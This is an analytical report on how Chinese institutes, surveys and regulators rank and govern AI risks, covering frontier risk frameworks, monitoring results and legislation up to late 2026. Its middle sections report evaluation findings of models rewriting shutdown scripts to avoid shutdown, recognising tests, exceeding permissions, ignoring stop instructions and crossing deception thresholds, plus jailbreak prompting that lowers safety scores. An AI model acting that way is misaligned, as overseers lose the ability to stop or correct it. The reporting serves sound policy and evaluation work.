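On these scales, a voice-cloning scam is urgent but each case is fairly local, so it calls for a rapid response in which platforms share reports and warn possible victims. Students learning less because an AI tutor gives them the answers is a slower and wider problem, which calls for long-term monitoring. Where a danger is both urgent and hard to reverse, developers should test for it before release, postpone the release if necessary, and keep the ability to take over or roll back the system afterwards.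 Everything else gets routine management. One group of risks can contain cases of several kinds, so the scheme does not produce a simple ranking of the five groups.

The report lists progress towards superintelligence among the cases that need safeguards before release. It says humanity has no rigorous scientific guarantee that it can control such a system, and that related research, development and use should proceed cautiously until the system is adequately safe. Zeng has taken a similar position for years. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the position of any institution or country.

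The same programme's 2025 report, *为人类共同福祉构建全球人工智能安全与治理体系*, was more of a list. It warned of cyberattacks, misuse of AI for weapons including missiles, and loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence. Some of its figures, such as a European count of 11,079 cyber incidents in a year, were not specific to AI. But its proposals were bold, and included international emergency protocols that would let governments suspend risky experiments and halt the deployment of models. The 2026 writers mostly propose smaller steps, such as common reporting forms, contact points and joint exercises. They also had better evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic had by then described incidents in which their models affected real systems during tests.

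The 2026 report also assesses how well 24 countries, including China, have prepared for frontier AI risks. It uses public information up to 31 August 2026 and rates each country on 22 indicators, broken down into 130 items. About two-thirds of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for setting standards. Only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and about a fifth for controlling how companies deploy AI. High-income countries did best overall. China is in the upper-middle-income group, which did relatively well on institutions and monitoring but worse on accountability.

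Most items are about whether a rule, body or report exists, so a country could score well with rules it rarely enforces. A few are about whether regulators have penalised or suspended a product. The writers say the assessment does not rank countries, and it is more useful as a guide to what they want governments to do next. The CAC organises the conference, so it will at least have heard the case for incident reporting and deployment controls.

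### Yellow lines and red lines

In their July 2025 Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI asked how close current models are to a level of danger that developers should not accept, rather than which risk matters most. They call this level a red line, and a yellow line below it serves as an early warning. Under the framework, a model in the green zone, below the yellow line, is suitable for routine release with continued monitoring. If a model is in the yellow zone, its developer should strengthen safeguards and control who can use it. If it is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development or release.

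An evaluator draws the yellow and red lines by considering together the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the abilities that would make the harm possible. For a cyberattack, for example, the source might be a gang of extortionists with little technical skill, and the setting might be an open-weight release that the gang can run without the developer's safeguards. The evaluator might put the yellow line at a model that helps the gang find and exploit software flaws, and the red line at a model that can carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

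A recent Chinese model would fall between those two lines. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model can help users find and exploit flaws but cannot complete an attack on a live target on its own. As a yellow-zone model, it would require controlled access, which is difficult to reconcile with open weights. The three-part analysis at least shows this conflict, because it considers the setting as well as the model's abilities.

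Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the scheme to seven kinds of risk. No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research, and only some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or strategic deception. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

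The cyberattack result is out of date. By September 2026, TC260 was citing tests in which advanced models completed multi-step attacks. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), assessed five areas and dropped biological and chemical risks. A second edition of the framework itself followed in July.

### Trends in the risk monitors

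Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that tracks models over time. Its first report, in late 2025, covered 15 developers. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the platform's highest risk index rose over the previous year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattack and 17% for chemical risks. These figures track the highest risk reached by any model so far, which cannot fall even if many other models become safer. The GPT and Claude families stayed at low levels.

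In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to AI Safety in China. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform a month earlier, so some of the increase may come from changes in its tests. Even so, a rise that large is hard to reconcile with the view that frontier risks are distant.

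The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng leads, has its own test suite, ForesightSafety Bench. It covers seven areas of basic safety, as well as robots, scientific research, social and environmental risks, and catastrophic and existential risks. The World Internet Conference paper, several of whose writers work at the institute, cites its finding that some models exceed their permissions or ignore a human instruction to stop.

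Concordia's DeepSeek assessment found that the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without added guardrails, and in 12% with them. But the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, especially on the shutdown benchmark, and Concordia advises caution in interpreting the result. The model also showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long.

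The main misuse concerns were cyberattacks and biology, where the model beat human baselines on some tests. Attackers who adapted their prompts lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 of those points, but anyone who runs the open weights themselves can leave the guardrails out.

### What companies have promised

Much of this testing depends on companies' goodwill. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, said China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Zhang said the rules rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

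The AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT leads, has tried to fill part of the gap with voluntary pledges. The 17 companies that signed its AI Safety Commitments in December 2024 promised to set up safety teams, carry out red-teaming, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models' limits and support research on frontier safety. An international pledge signed in Seoul earlier that year also covered capability thresholds and release decisions. The original Chinese text of the Alliance's commitments has no comparable threshold, so a signatory could run every test and still release a model that did badly. In early February 2026, 13 companies signed further commitments on agents, just as officials began warning about the "Lobster" agent.

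Outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies keep these promises. Alibaba and DeepSeek were among four of nine companies studied that did not answer a survey by the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This is weak evidence of neglect, since the group is foreign and xAI and the French company Mistral did not answer either. DeepSeek's decision to pay for Concordia's assessment and let it publish the shutdown result is stronger evidence of some commitment. By October 2026 ByteDance also had a new safety department, and Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, but it is unclear whether the pledges influenced either step.

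### Likelihood against severity

The institutes agree more about cyberattacks than about any other frontier risk. CAICT has tested for them at length, a World Internet Conference paper puts them in its most pressing group of risks, and Concordia named them as a main concern with DeepSeek's model. The institutes agree much less about biological weapons, which CAICT's report omitted.

CAICT and the World Internet Conference disagree most sharply about severe harms that have not happened yet. CAICT gives a risk lower priority if it is unlikely. The World Internet Conference accepts that nobody knows how likely catastrophic risks are, but it treats a short time to intervene as a reason for urgency, and a system that escaped its operators would leave very little time. Even when the two agree on the facts, CAICT's method can therefore rate a danger medium-low while the Conference's method supports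 testing before release. This matters to developers because monitoring costs them almost nothing, while a test that can delay a release may cost them a great deal.

Some of the disagreement may also be about what "loss of control" means. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes between a system no longer working as people intended and people losing the ability to operate and manage it. CAICT gave its low ranking to a future AGI with self-awareness, while Concordia tests existing models for behavior such as tampering with a shutdown script. CAICT could therefore accept all of Concordia's results and keep its ranking, although it would need to list the shutdown problem under another category.

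Each institute's ranking also suits its sponsor and readers. CAICT answers to a ministry that promotes industry, and it needs companies to volunteer for tests. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a separate governance report from January, describes safety as a core that companies should embed in the "flywheel" of development. Its four authors came from CAICT, the industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. People in those jobs would naturally favour risks that a company can test for and fix. The only results the report gives from CAICT's safety benchmark are for hallucinations, and all fifteen models had error rates above 10%.

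The World Internet Conference addresses foreign governments as well as Chinese ones. Its report leaves out military AI and spreads its criticism over 24 countries, which makes it easier for everyone to accept. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia study only frontier risks, so their work cannot show whether they would rank loss of control above fraud or political content. Concordia also has a commercial interest in demand for safety testing. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia's assessment, although the two agreed the fee in advance and DeepSeek could not veto the findings. The account of CAICT's ranking comes from Concordia's newsletter, and Concordia takes frontier risks more seriously than CAICT's report did.

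CAICT's ranking is probably the most useful for forecasting, because CAICT helps to write standards and its method favours problems that a standard can address. But the people behind the different rankings now work together. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory. One of the vice-chairs is CAICT's Wei Kai, who also contributed to the World Internet Conference's report. At the group's first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's priorities for the year, published four days later, were the grading of AI applications, companies' security capabilities, humanlike companions, agents, guardrails and data protection. Loss of control was not on the list, but the group has some room to work on it under agents and guardrails.

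## Surveys and systematic counts of documents

Surveys and counts of the risks in official documents should give a broader picture of Chinese views than the rankings published by CAICT and the World Internet Conference, which small groups of specialists wrote. A survey can reach thousands of people, and a count can cover dozens of documents. However, the available surveys covered students, researchers and the public but no officials, and the main document counts stopped in 2024.

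### Students at two elite universities

In April 2024, researchers questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University for the *Survey* of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute that follows China. They recruited students through the universities' "Treehole" platforms, which only current students can use, and paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan. The students volunteered, so this was not a random sample. About 60% were men, which matched the researchers' estimate for the two universities, but neither university publishes its gender ratio.

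| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35.2% | 43.3% | 21% |
| AI will develop safely without US–China cooperation | 25.7% | 60.7% | 13.6% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 32.6% | 17.5% |
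| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3% | 63.7% | 19.0% |

Students' answers about extreme risk depended heavily on the question. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the risks of AI, existential risk received the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance or loss of privacy (26.6%). A student could consistently give both answers by thinking that AI probably won't kill everyone but that this is the worst thing it might do.

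The survey's largest majority was the 85.3% of students who wanted regulation, but the question named no agency, rule or cost. The Jamestown Foundation cites one American poll in which 82% supported regulating AI, and another in which only 55% wanted a federal agency to regulate it the way the government regulates medicines. Support dropped similarly in Zeng Yi's polling in China, where 91% of respondents supported mandatory safety and ethics frameworks for AI models, but only 27.4% wanted to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 (Henshall, Time, 2023). The students' answer is therefore poor evidence of support for any particular rule. It would also help to know how many of them want the government to regulate other industries, since that figure might be just as high.

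Some students may have given the answers they thought were safe. The survey was anonymous, but they had to submit their WeChat IDs to get paid. On the two most political questions, about regulation and cooperation with the United States, most students gave answers that Beijing would like. But surveillance is a less obvious choice for someone trying to please the authorities, so students probably did not choose every answer out of caution.

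More importantly, these students have no part in writing the next few years' rules. Some will eventually work in ministries or run AI companies, but their views may change by then.

Their optimism resembles that of the wider Chinese public. In a 2022 Ipsos poll, 78% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites a more recent figure of over 85%, compared with less than 45% in the United States. The essay argues that such answers may hide fear. Over 24 million workers had lost jobs in China's state sector by the end of 1999, and many people concluded that anyone who missed the next big change would be left with nothing. People with that history might call AI beneficial because they feel it is too risky to ignore. If so, people who sound enthusiastic in polls might still welcome rules that protect jobs.

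Small academic comparisons cannot settle this question. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) also found more optimism about AI in China than in Germany, but it used a convenience sample of 60 Chinese and 52 German participants.

### Surveys of Chinese researchers

The closest thing to a survey of Chinese AI experts is more than five years old. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports 1,032 valid responses collected between May and July 2021, partly through a questionnaire shared on WeChat. It uses "strong AI" to mean both human-level AI and superintelligence. Only about 29% of the respondents worked in AI (roughly 146 scholars and 152 developers). Sixty-three respondents were fellows of, or held similar honours from, Chinese AI and computing organisations.

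Among all respondents, 68% said strong AI would pose an existential risk to humans, and 77% said people should develop it anyway. Among the honoured experts, the figures were 72% and 79%. There were so few experts that the four-point gap on existential risk amounts to two or three people. Respondents who worked in AI were less convinced of the danger than other respondents.

The 68% is much higher than the 17% of students who thought AI could threaten the human race. This is probably partly because Zeng and Sun asked about the dangers of strong AI, while only half the students expected AI to overtake humans at all. Zeng and Sun also did not ask how likely a disaster was, so people who answered "yes" could have put the chance anywhere from one in a thousand to near certainty.

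Two Jamestown Foundation articles misreport these results. In Zeng's survey, 89% of participants gave some date for strong AI, including "after 2120", and the most common answer was 2050. The foundation's article on the students says that around 90% expected strong AI only "after 2120". The survey was about strong AI, predates ChatGPT, and found that most respondents wanted development to go ahead. *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* calls it the latest survey available and says it found most experts negative about developing large language models.

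International surveys include some Chinese researchers, but usually group them in ways that make their views hard to isolate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found that researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees gave a median estimate of 28 years until human-level AI, compared with 76 years for those with American degrees. Many of the Asian respondents had since moved abroad. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers who had graduated in Asia gave a median 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, twice the figure for North American and European graduates. "Asia" also includes India, Japan and South Korea, so this is only weak evidence that Chinese researchers worry more.

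*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from June and July 2024 that asked 4,260 researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, compared with 10.6% for malicious use. These answers are much calmer than those in the previous survey, but the two surveys asked different questions and do not necessarily conflict. A researcher could believe there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud. About 300 respondents worked in China. If they answered like everyone else, about nine of them named existential risk, which is too few to analyse. The survey was also only in English, which probably left out some researchers who work mainly in Chinese.

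All of this research took place before TC260 published the first edition of its Framework in September 2024, so it cannot show how Chinese researchers reacted to the agents of 2026 or to models breaking out of test environments.

### The missing survey of officials

American researchers have surveyed local US officials about AI more than once. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) draws on survey waves from 2022 and 2023, and an earlier study surveyed 690 officials. No sound survey of Chinese officials about AI seems to be public.

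Without a survey of officials, outsiders cannot tell what share of staff at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) expect AI to escape human control, or whether officials in the industry ministry worry less than those in the security ministry. They also cannot tell how many of the officials who repeat Xi's phrase about human control believe the danger is real.

This makes forecasting harder. Officials who already feared loss of control might write a standard fairly quickly if someone devised a good test for it, but the others would probably act only after a serious accident. A survey might not show which group is larger, since officials have more to lose than students by giving an unwelcome answer.

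### How researchers code documents

Officials do publish documents, and researchers can study those systematically through "coding", which means sorting passages into categories. A typical study goes like this:

1. The researchers decide which documents to include, for example only national policies from 2023 onwards.
2. They write a codebook, which lists the categories and defines each one. They can adapt an existing list or build one from the texts.
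3. They read each document line by line and assign every relevant passage to one or more categories.
4. A second person checks the assignments, and the researchers resolve disagreements.
5. They count the categories or compare them between countries.

Each step involves judgement. In its 2024 guidance, for example, TC260 asked companies to be careful with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. A coder could record this as three risks or as one. If the codebook has a single category for "dangerous capabilities", the coder will group this passage with others about chemical weapons, and the count will not show which danger the committee meant.

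### AIR 2024

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) is the broadest of these studies. Its researchers coded eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. They drew their categories from the texts, identifying 314 specific risks and grouping them into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four.

The Chinese texts were the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and ethics review, plus TC260's guidance on generative AI. Together they covered 23 of the 45 categories, as many as the EU texts and slightly more than the American executive order, which covered 20. The Chinese texts were also the most detailed. They were strongest on content and social control, and China was the only government to name "disrupting social order" as a risk. China's generative AI rule was also the only text to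 list damage to dignity, honour and reputation.

Chinese companies had largely copied the risk categories in the state's generative AI rule. DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies covered more than 90% of them. The policies left out unsafe autonomous operation and AI advice in heavily regulated fields such as medicine, although both companies' terms made users responsible for the risks. A company's list of banned uses is therefore weak evidence of what its own staff fear.

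The study was unlikely to find much about loss of control. The researchers mainly wanted to compare what governments and companies prohibit, so they left out the policies in which companies say when they would hold back a dangerous model.

### Overlap between Chinese and American documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for subjects on which the two countries might cooperate. The researchers collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024 and extracted 430 passages, 241 of them Chinese. Thirteen of the Chinese documents came from companies, and two were scholars' drafts of an AI law. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country tells its own people.

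They called the overlap on a risk "strong" if nearly all the material agreed, "moderate" if there was some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

| Risk | Overlap | What the Chinese documents contained |
|---|---|---|
| Too little transparency for users | Strong | Requirements to disclose information about models and recommendations |
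| Poor reliability | Strong | Plans for standards and some required testing |
| Lack of robustness | Moderate | Concern about how opaque models behave |
| Bias and discrimination | Moderate | Concern about many of the same groups as in American texts |
| Models nobody can interpret | Moderate | Frequent concern, usually as a problem built into AI |
| Dangerous capabilities | Moderate | Some concern about weapons and malware, but little about persuasion |
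| Weak cybersecurity | Moderate | More attention to general system security than in American texts |
| Privacy | Weak | A different emphasis, with less on privacy-protecting technology |

The grades measure agreement, not how much China cares about each risk. Privacy received a weak grade although China has a law on personal information, which Siddiqui and colleagues excluded because it was not specifically about AI. They found some concern in the Chinese documents about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but much more in the American ones. CAICT's safety test included hazardous chemicals, but under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography.

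Two of the researchers graded each overlap independently and then settled their disagreements, but the team did not calculate how often its coders agreed. The American side of the comparison also relied heavily on President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor has since rescinded.

Both studies are now mainly useful as history. Their documents were collected before TC260 published the three editions of its Framework, which contain increasingly detailed passages on weapons, agents and loss of control. In July 2026 Xi himself called for measures to "forestall loss of control", in the translation MIRI quotes. DigiChina's *Forum* describes that explicit reference as new. If researchers repeated the studies today, they would probably find much more Chinese material on frontier risk, though most of it would still be in non-binding texts.

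### Why mentions do not measure priority

Counting how often a document mentions a risk doesn't measure how strictly the document regulates it. Suppose a ministry's measure on AI in schools has twelve passages telling schools to pay attention to bias, and one sentence that forbids companies to keep recordings of pupils' voices and lets the ministry fine any company that does. Bias would score twelve times higher in a count, but a company's lawyers would start with the rule on recordings because the company could be fined for breaking it.

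The EU texts examined in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* name 23 categories of risk, but the AI Act attaches mandatory requirements to only seven. For China, the study combined binding rules with TC260's guidance and did not report how many categories carry mandatory requirements.

The categories can also inflate a count. The same study combined each type of discrimination with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as race and age, to get 60 separate risks. It did much the same for privacy and got 72. These two subjects therefore account for 132 of the 314 risks, a share that reflects the study's method more than how much anyone worries about them.

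Chinese officials often quote their leaders, so thirty documents that mention the same risk may reflect only one independent judgement. Keyword searches can also count different concerns as one, because "controllable" and "loss of control" each have more than one meaning.

Collections of quotations, such as MIRI's memo, are even less suitable for measuring how common a view is. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, looked for Chinese statements that acknowledged extreme dangers, and they say they did not try to be comprehensive. They could have assembled their collection whether a tenth or nine-tenths of China's experts were worried.

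## What binding rules and legislative plans show

Binding rules are the best public evidence of which AI harms the Chinese state will commit resources to controlling. Regulating a risk, unlike naming it, requires a ministry to win over other agencies, make companies spend money and find staff to check on them. So far, the rules mainly control the content AI products show the public. They do less about privacy, consumers, workers and research ethics, and very little about frontier risk.

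### The general rules

The main rules build on one another. China Briefing, a business information service, describes a "regulatory chain" that starts with rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, then covers generative AI, and then humanlike companions. The table lists the three general rules in that chain, a standard that turns the third rule's requirements into tests, and the AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law.

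| Text and start date | Harms it addresses | Main duties | Sanctions | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm provisions, March 2022 | Harmful content in feeds, addiction, unfair pricing, pressure on delivery workers | Register certain algorithms; let users switch off personalisation | Warnings, suspension, fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information; a State Council regulation on internet services |
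| Deep synthesis provisions, January 2023 | Fake news, fraud, misuse of faces and voices | Check users' identities; label output; obtain consent; register | Those in existing laws | The same |
| Interim Measures on generative AI, August 2023 | Banned content, discrimination, violations of privacy and intellectual property | Assess and register certain services; remove banned content; use lawful training data | Those in existing laws; otherwise warnings and suspension | The same three laws, plus the law on scientific progress |
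| GB/T 45654, November 2025 | 31 listed risks | Test training data and answers | None of its own | Standardization Law |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, January 2026 | AI risks in general | None for companies | None | Itself a law |

The algorithm provisions cover a wide range of harms. They forbid shopping apps from charging customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits, and they require delivery platforms to improve the software that sets couriers' pay and hours. The registration duty is much narrower. It applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", roughly those through which people could spread views or organise, so an algorithm does not have to be registered just because it underpays couriers.

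The CAC used the same test in its deepfake and generative AI rules. The test is probably the clearest sign in these texts of the agency's priorities, because it determines which companies' paperwork officials read.

The fines are a much worse guide to how concerned officials are. A fine of 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000) would hardly affect a large platform. But the State Council generally caps the fines ministries can set at that amount, so the low figure reflects the CAC's limited powers, not a lack of concern. The power to suspend a service is a far more serious threat to a company.

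### Who the generative AI rule covers

Seven agencies issued the Interim Measures in July 2023. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

If a laboratory trains a model that can help design a pathogen and only its own staff use it, the Interim Measures do not apply. They do apply to a small horoscope chatbot that a start-up puts online. Drawing the line at public access is sensible for a rule about public speech, but not for one about dangerous abilities.

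Article 4 lists content that services offered to the public must avoid, starting with political content, such as incitement to subvert state power or split the country, followed by terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and harmful false information. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and privacy, and make their output more accurate. Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion. If a provider finds that its model has produced illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities.

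The lead drafters of two AI laws proposed by scholars have defended the exemption for research. In a 2025 article in Science, written with colleagues from Alibaba, DeepSeek and elsewhere, they argued that China helps innovation by regulating services while exempting research and the release of open models, according to AI Safety in China. But they also accepted that people might misuse open models in extreme ways, and suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models.

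AI Safety in China reports that Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, of Tongji University's law school, also think China has no adequate system for judging the risks of open models or tracking how they spread. They therefore want a permanent centre to assess these models. They think open models do not urgently need regulation, though a jump in abilities could quickly change that.

### The 31 risks

GB/T 45654 is the standard behind the 31 risks that the China Media Project used to argue that official "safety" still means political control. The standard sorts them into five groups:

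- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values"
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial offences, such as leaking trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation
- two kinds of inaccurate or unreliable answer, for services such as medical advice

Political and other banned content therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the list, but the tests give it more weight. TC260's 2024 guidance, on which the standard was based, called for at least 50 test questions on each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others. To pass, a model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of questions and refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse.

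TC260 also required that models refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions. These questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so to pass, a company has to train its model to discuss these subjects acceptably, which is more work than building a chatbot that avoids politics altogether.

None of the 31 risks is specifically about weapons, hacking or loss of control, so a developer could pass every test without learning whether its model can help someone attack a power grid.

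Although the standard is only recommended, most companies probably treat its tests as compulsory, because they need the authorities to accept their security assessments.

### The clause in the Cybersecurity Law

On 28 October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI, Article 20, to the Cybersecurity Law. It commits the state to support AI research, data and computing power, to improve ethical rules, and to strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety oversight.

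AI Safety in China calls the clause mainly a policy signal, because it sits in a chapter on what the state will support and creates no binding obligations for developers. But Zhi Zhenfeng, a law researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), told Legal Daily that the clause provides a solid legal basis for making AI trustworthy, reliable and controllable.

Both could be right. If the CAC wanted to issue a measure on monitoring advanced models, its lawyers could cite Article 20 as the required higher-level legal basis. But Article 20 is a promise about what the state will do, so it is a weak basis for imposing a duty on private developers, especially an expensive one such as delaying a release.

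The same revision that made a general commitment on AI risk also raised the maximum fine for network operators that fail to deal with banned content from 500,000 yuan to 10 million, a twentyfold increase.

### What officials enforce

Much of the enforcement happens before a product launches, when officials review its registration. Yicai reported that Shanghai announced 16 newly registered generative AI services on 27 July 2026 and another 17 in September. Apple also went through this process, and its AI service was on a Shanghai list in mid-July. These numbers show that officials are using the system, but not how many applications they rejected or why.

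In June 2025, almost two years after the Interim Measures took effect, Shanghai's cyberspace office announced action against several generative AI websites. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) describes this as the first publicly disclosed case of a Chinese regulator formally penalising domestic companies under the deepfake and generative AI rules.

The office had already ordered the services offline because they lacked security assessments or safeguards. Inspectors then found that three companies had put theirs back online without approval. The office summoned these companies, ordered them to fix the problems and opened investigations.

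Its examples included a website that cloned a user's voice without consent, fake images of public figures, instructions for exposing people's private information, and pornographic or violent pictures. None involved criticism of the Party. That might be because the companies had controlled political content well, or because officials prefer to publicise cases that ordinary people will approve of, but one announcement is not enough to tell which.

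The CAC was also running a national campaign against the misuse of AI. It said in June 2025 that the first stage had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content. The agency chose what to count, though, and removing a post takes much less effort than investigating a developer.

None of this enforcement shows how seriously officials take frontier risk. The general rules don't require testing for dangerous abilities, so inspectors can't punish a failure to test.

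### Duties that go beyond content

The most interesting exception is a research ethics rule that the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued in final form on 2 April 2026. It requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees, which must review AI projects before they go ahead. The rule therefore covers research that the Interim Measures exempt.

The final text is stricter than the draft in one respect. The draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit", and the ministries removed that phrase, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Some high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts. Organisations may pay a service centre to conduct reviews, but one centre may not do both reviews of the same project.

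CSET's translation of the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, summarises the purpose of the reviews as confirming that technology does not endanger human lives or undermine the Party-led social order. The rule's effect on frontier research will depend on standards that CAICT and another institute plan to write. Without a test for deception, a committee may approve a project after checking little more than its consent forms.

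Personal data has stronger protection, because China has a separate law on it with large fines. More specific rules, standards or guidance now cover labels on AI content, AI companions, agents, emergencies and technology exports. The state therefore regulates much besides political speech, but its oldest and best-developed system is for controlling content, and new AI rules have tended to borrow from it.

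### The AI law that left the plan

A comprehensive AI law could change this pattern. The State Council's 2023 and 2024 legislative plans listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing to send to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. In 2025 the State Council dropped the item and promised only to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI", in Geopolitechs' translation. The Standing Committee told the relevant departments to research and draft bills on the subject, which it would consider "as appropriate".

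Zhang Linghan, who led one of the scholars' drafts, argued that the change did not mean AI legislation had become less important or urgent. She thought the new wording allowed for several laws on data, algorithms and particular uses of AI alongside a general one. She noted that the stamp tax law and a revision of the company law had also disappeared from annual plans but still passed.

Her examples show that a bill can pass after being left out of a legislative plan, but not how often this happens, because she chose bills that eventually passed. A forecaster would also need to know how many omitted bills never returned.

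Some legislators kept calling for an AI law. In 2025 Quan Heng, the Party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, and several other deputies proposed one that, like the European Union's AI Act, would ban some uses of AI, regulate high-risk systems strictly and put lighter duties on the rest. The newsletter Geopolitechs said the legislature was unlikely to adopt such a comprehensive law, given China's competition with the United States.

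The proposal had little visible effect. Deputies submitted 268 bills that year. In *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, Changhao found no meaningful news of the AI law in the committees' year-end reports.

### How the official language changed in 2026

Official interest revived in 2026. In March, Justice Minister He Rong promised to "accelerate research" on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). This was a modest promise, since research can go on for years.

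The signals in April were mixed. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) treated an article by Wang Hongyu, who works for the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, as a sign of new priorities. Wang is a division chief in a research office, although MLex calls him a senior official, and his article built on a speech from 2024. The article is better evidence of one option under discussion than of a decision by the leadership. The same month, two articles in state media argued against a single AI law. One said "conditions are not ripe", and according to AI Safety in China, the articles described such a law as too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

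The State Council seems to have disagreed. In its legislative plan, published on 11 May, it promised to "accelerate comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. This was more ambitious than the 2025 wording, which did not include "comprehensive". But the Standing Committee, which would pass the law, had not committed itself to a date. In its plan for 2026, as quoted by Legal Daily, it still only told departments to research and draft, with deliberation to follow if appropriate.

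MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that the State Council's plan also said supporting legislation should cover data, computing power, algorithms, data property rights, cybersecurity, supply-chain security and major uses of AI. Apart from cybersecurity, these topics concern what the industry needs and how people use its products. The list does not include severe risks from the most capable models.

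Officials then repeated the promise several times. On 31 July the state planning commission said it would speed up work on an AI law, according to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 23 October the Party's cyberspace commission issued a five-year plan that called for basic legislation on AI, as Beijing News' *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发* (2026) reported. The plan listed AI alongside telecommunications, on which Chinese officials have been trying to write a law for decades, so an AI law may also take a long time.

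At the press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the planning commission described two tracks. One was the comprehensive law, which would provide the main structure of China's AI legislation. The other was a set of laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, together with safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to Caixin. This sounds close to the arrangement Zhang Linghan described in 2025.

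Three days later the Standing Committee closed a session without passing an AI law. It adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, revised the Water Law and amended 15 other laws in a single decision, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

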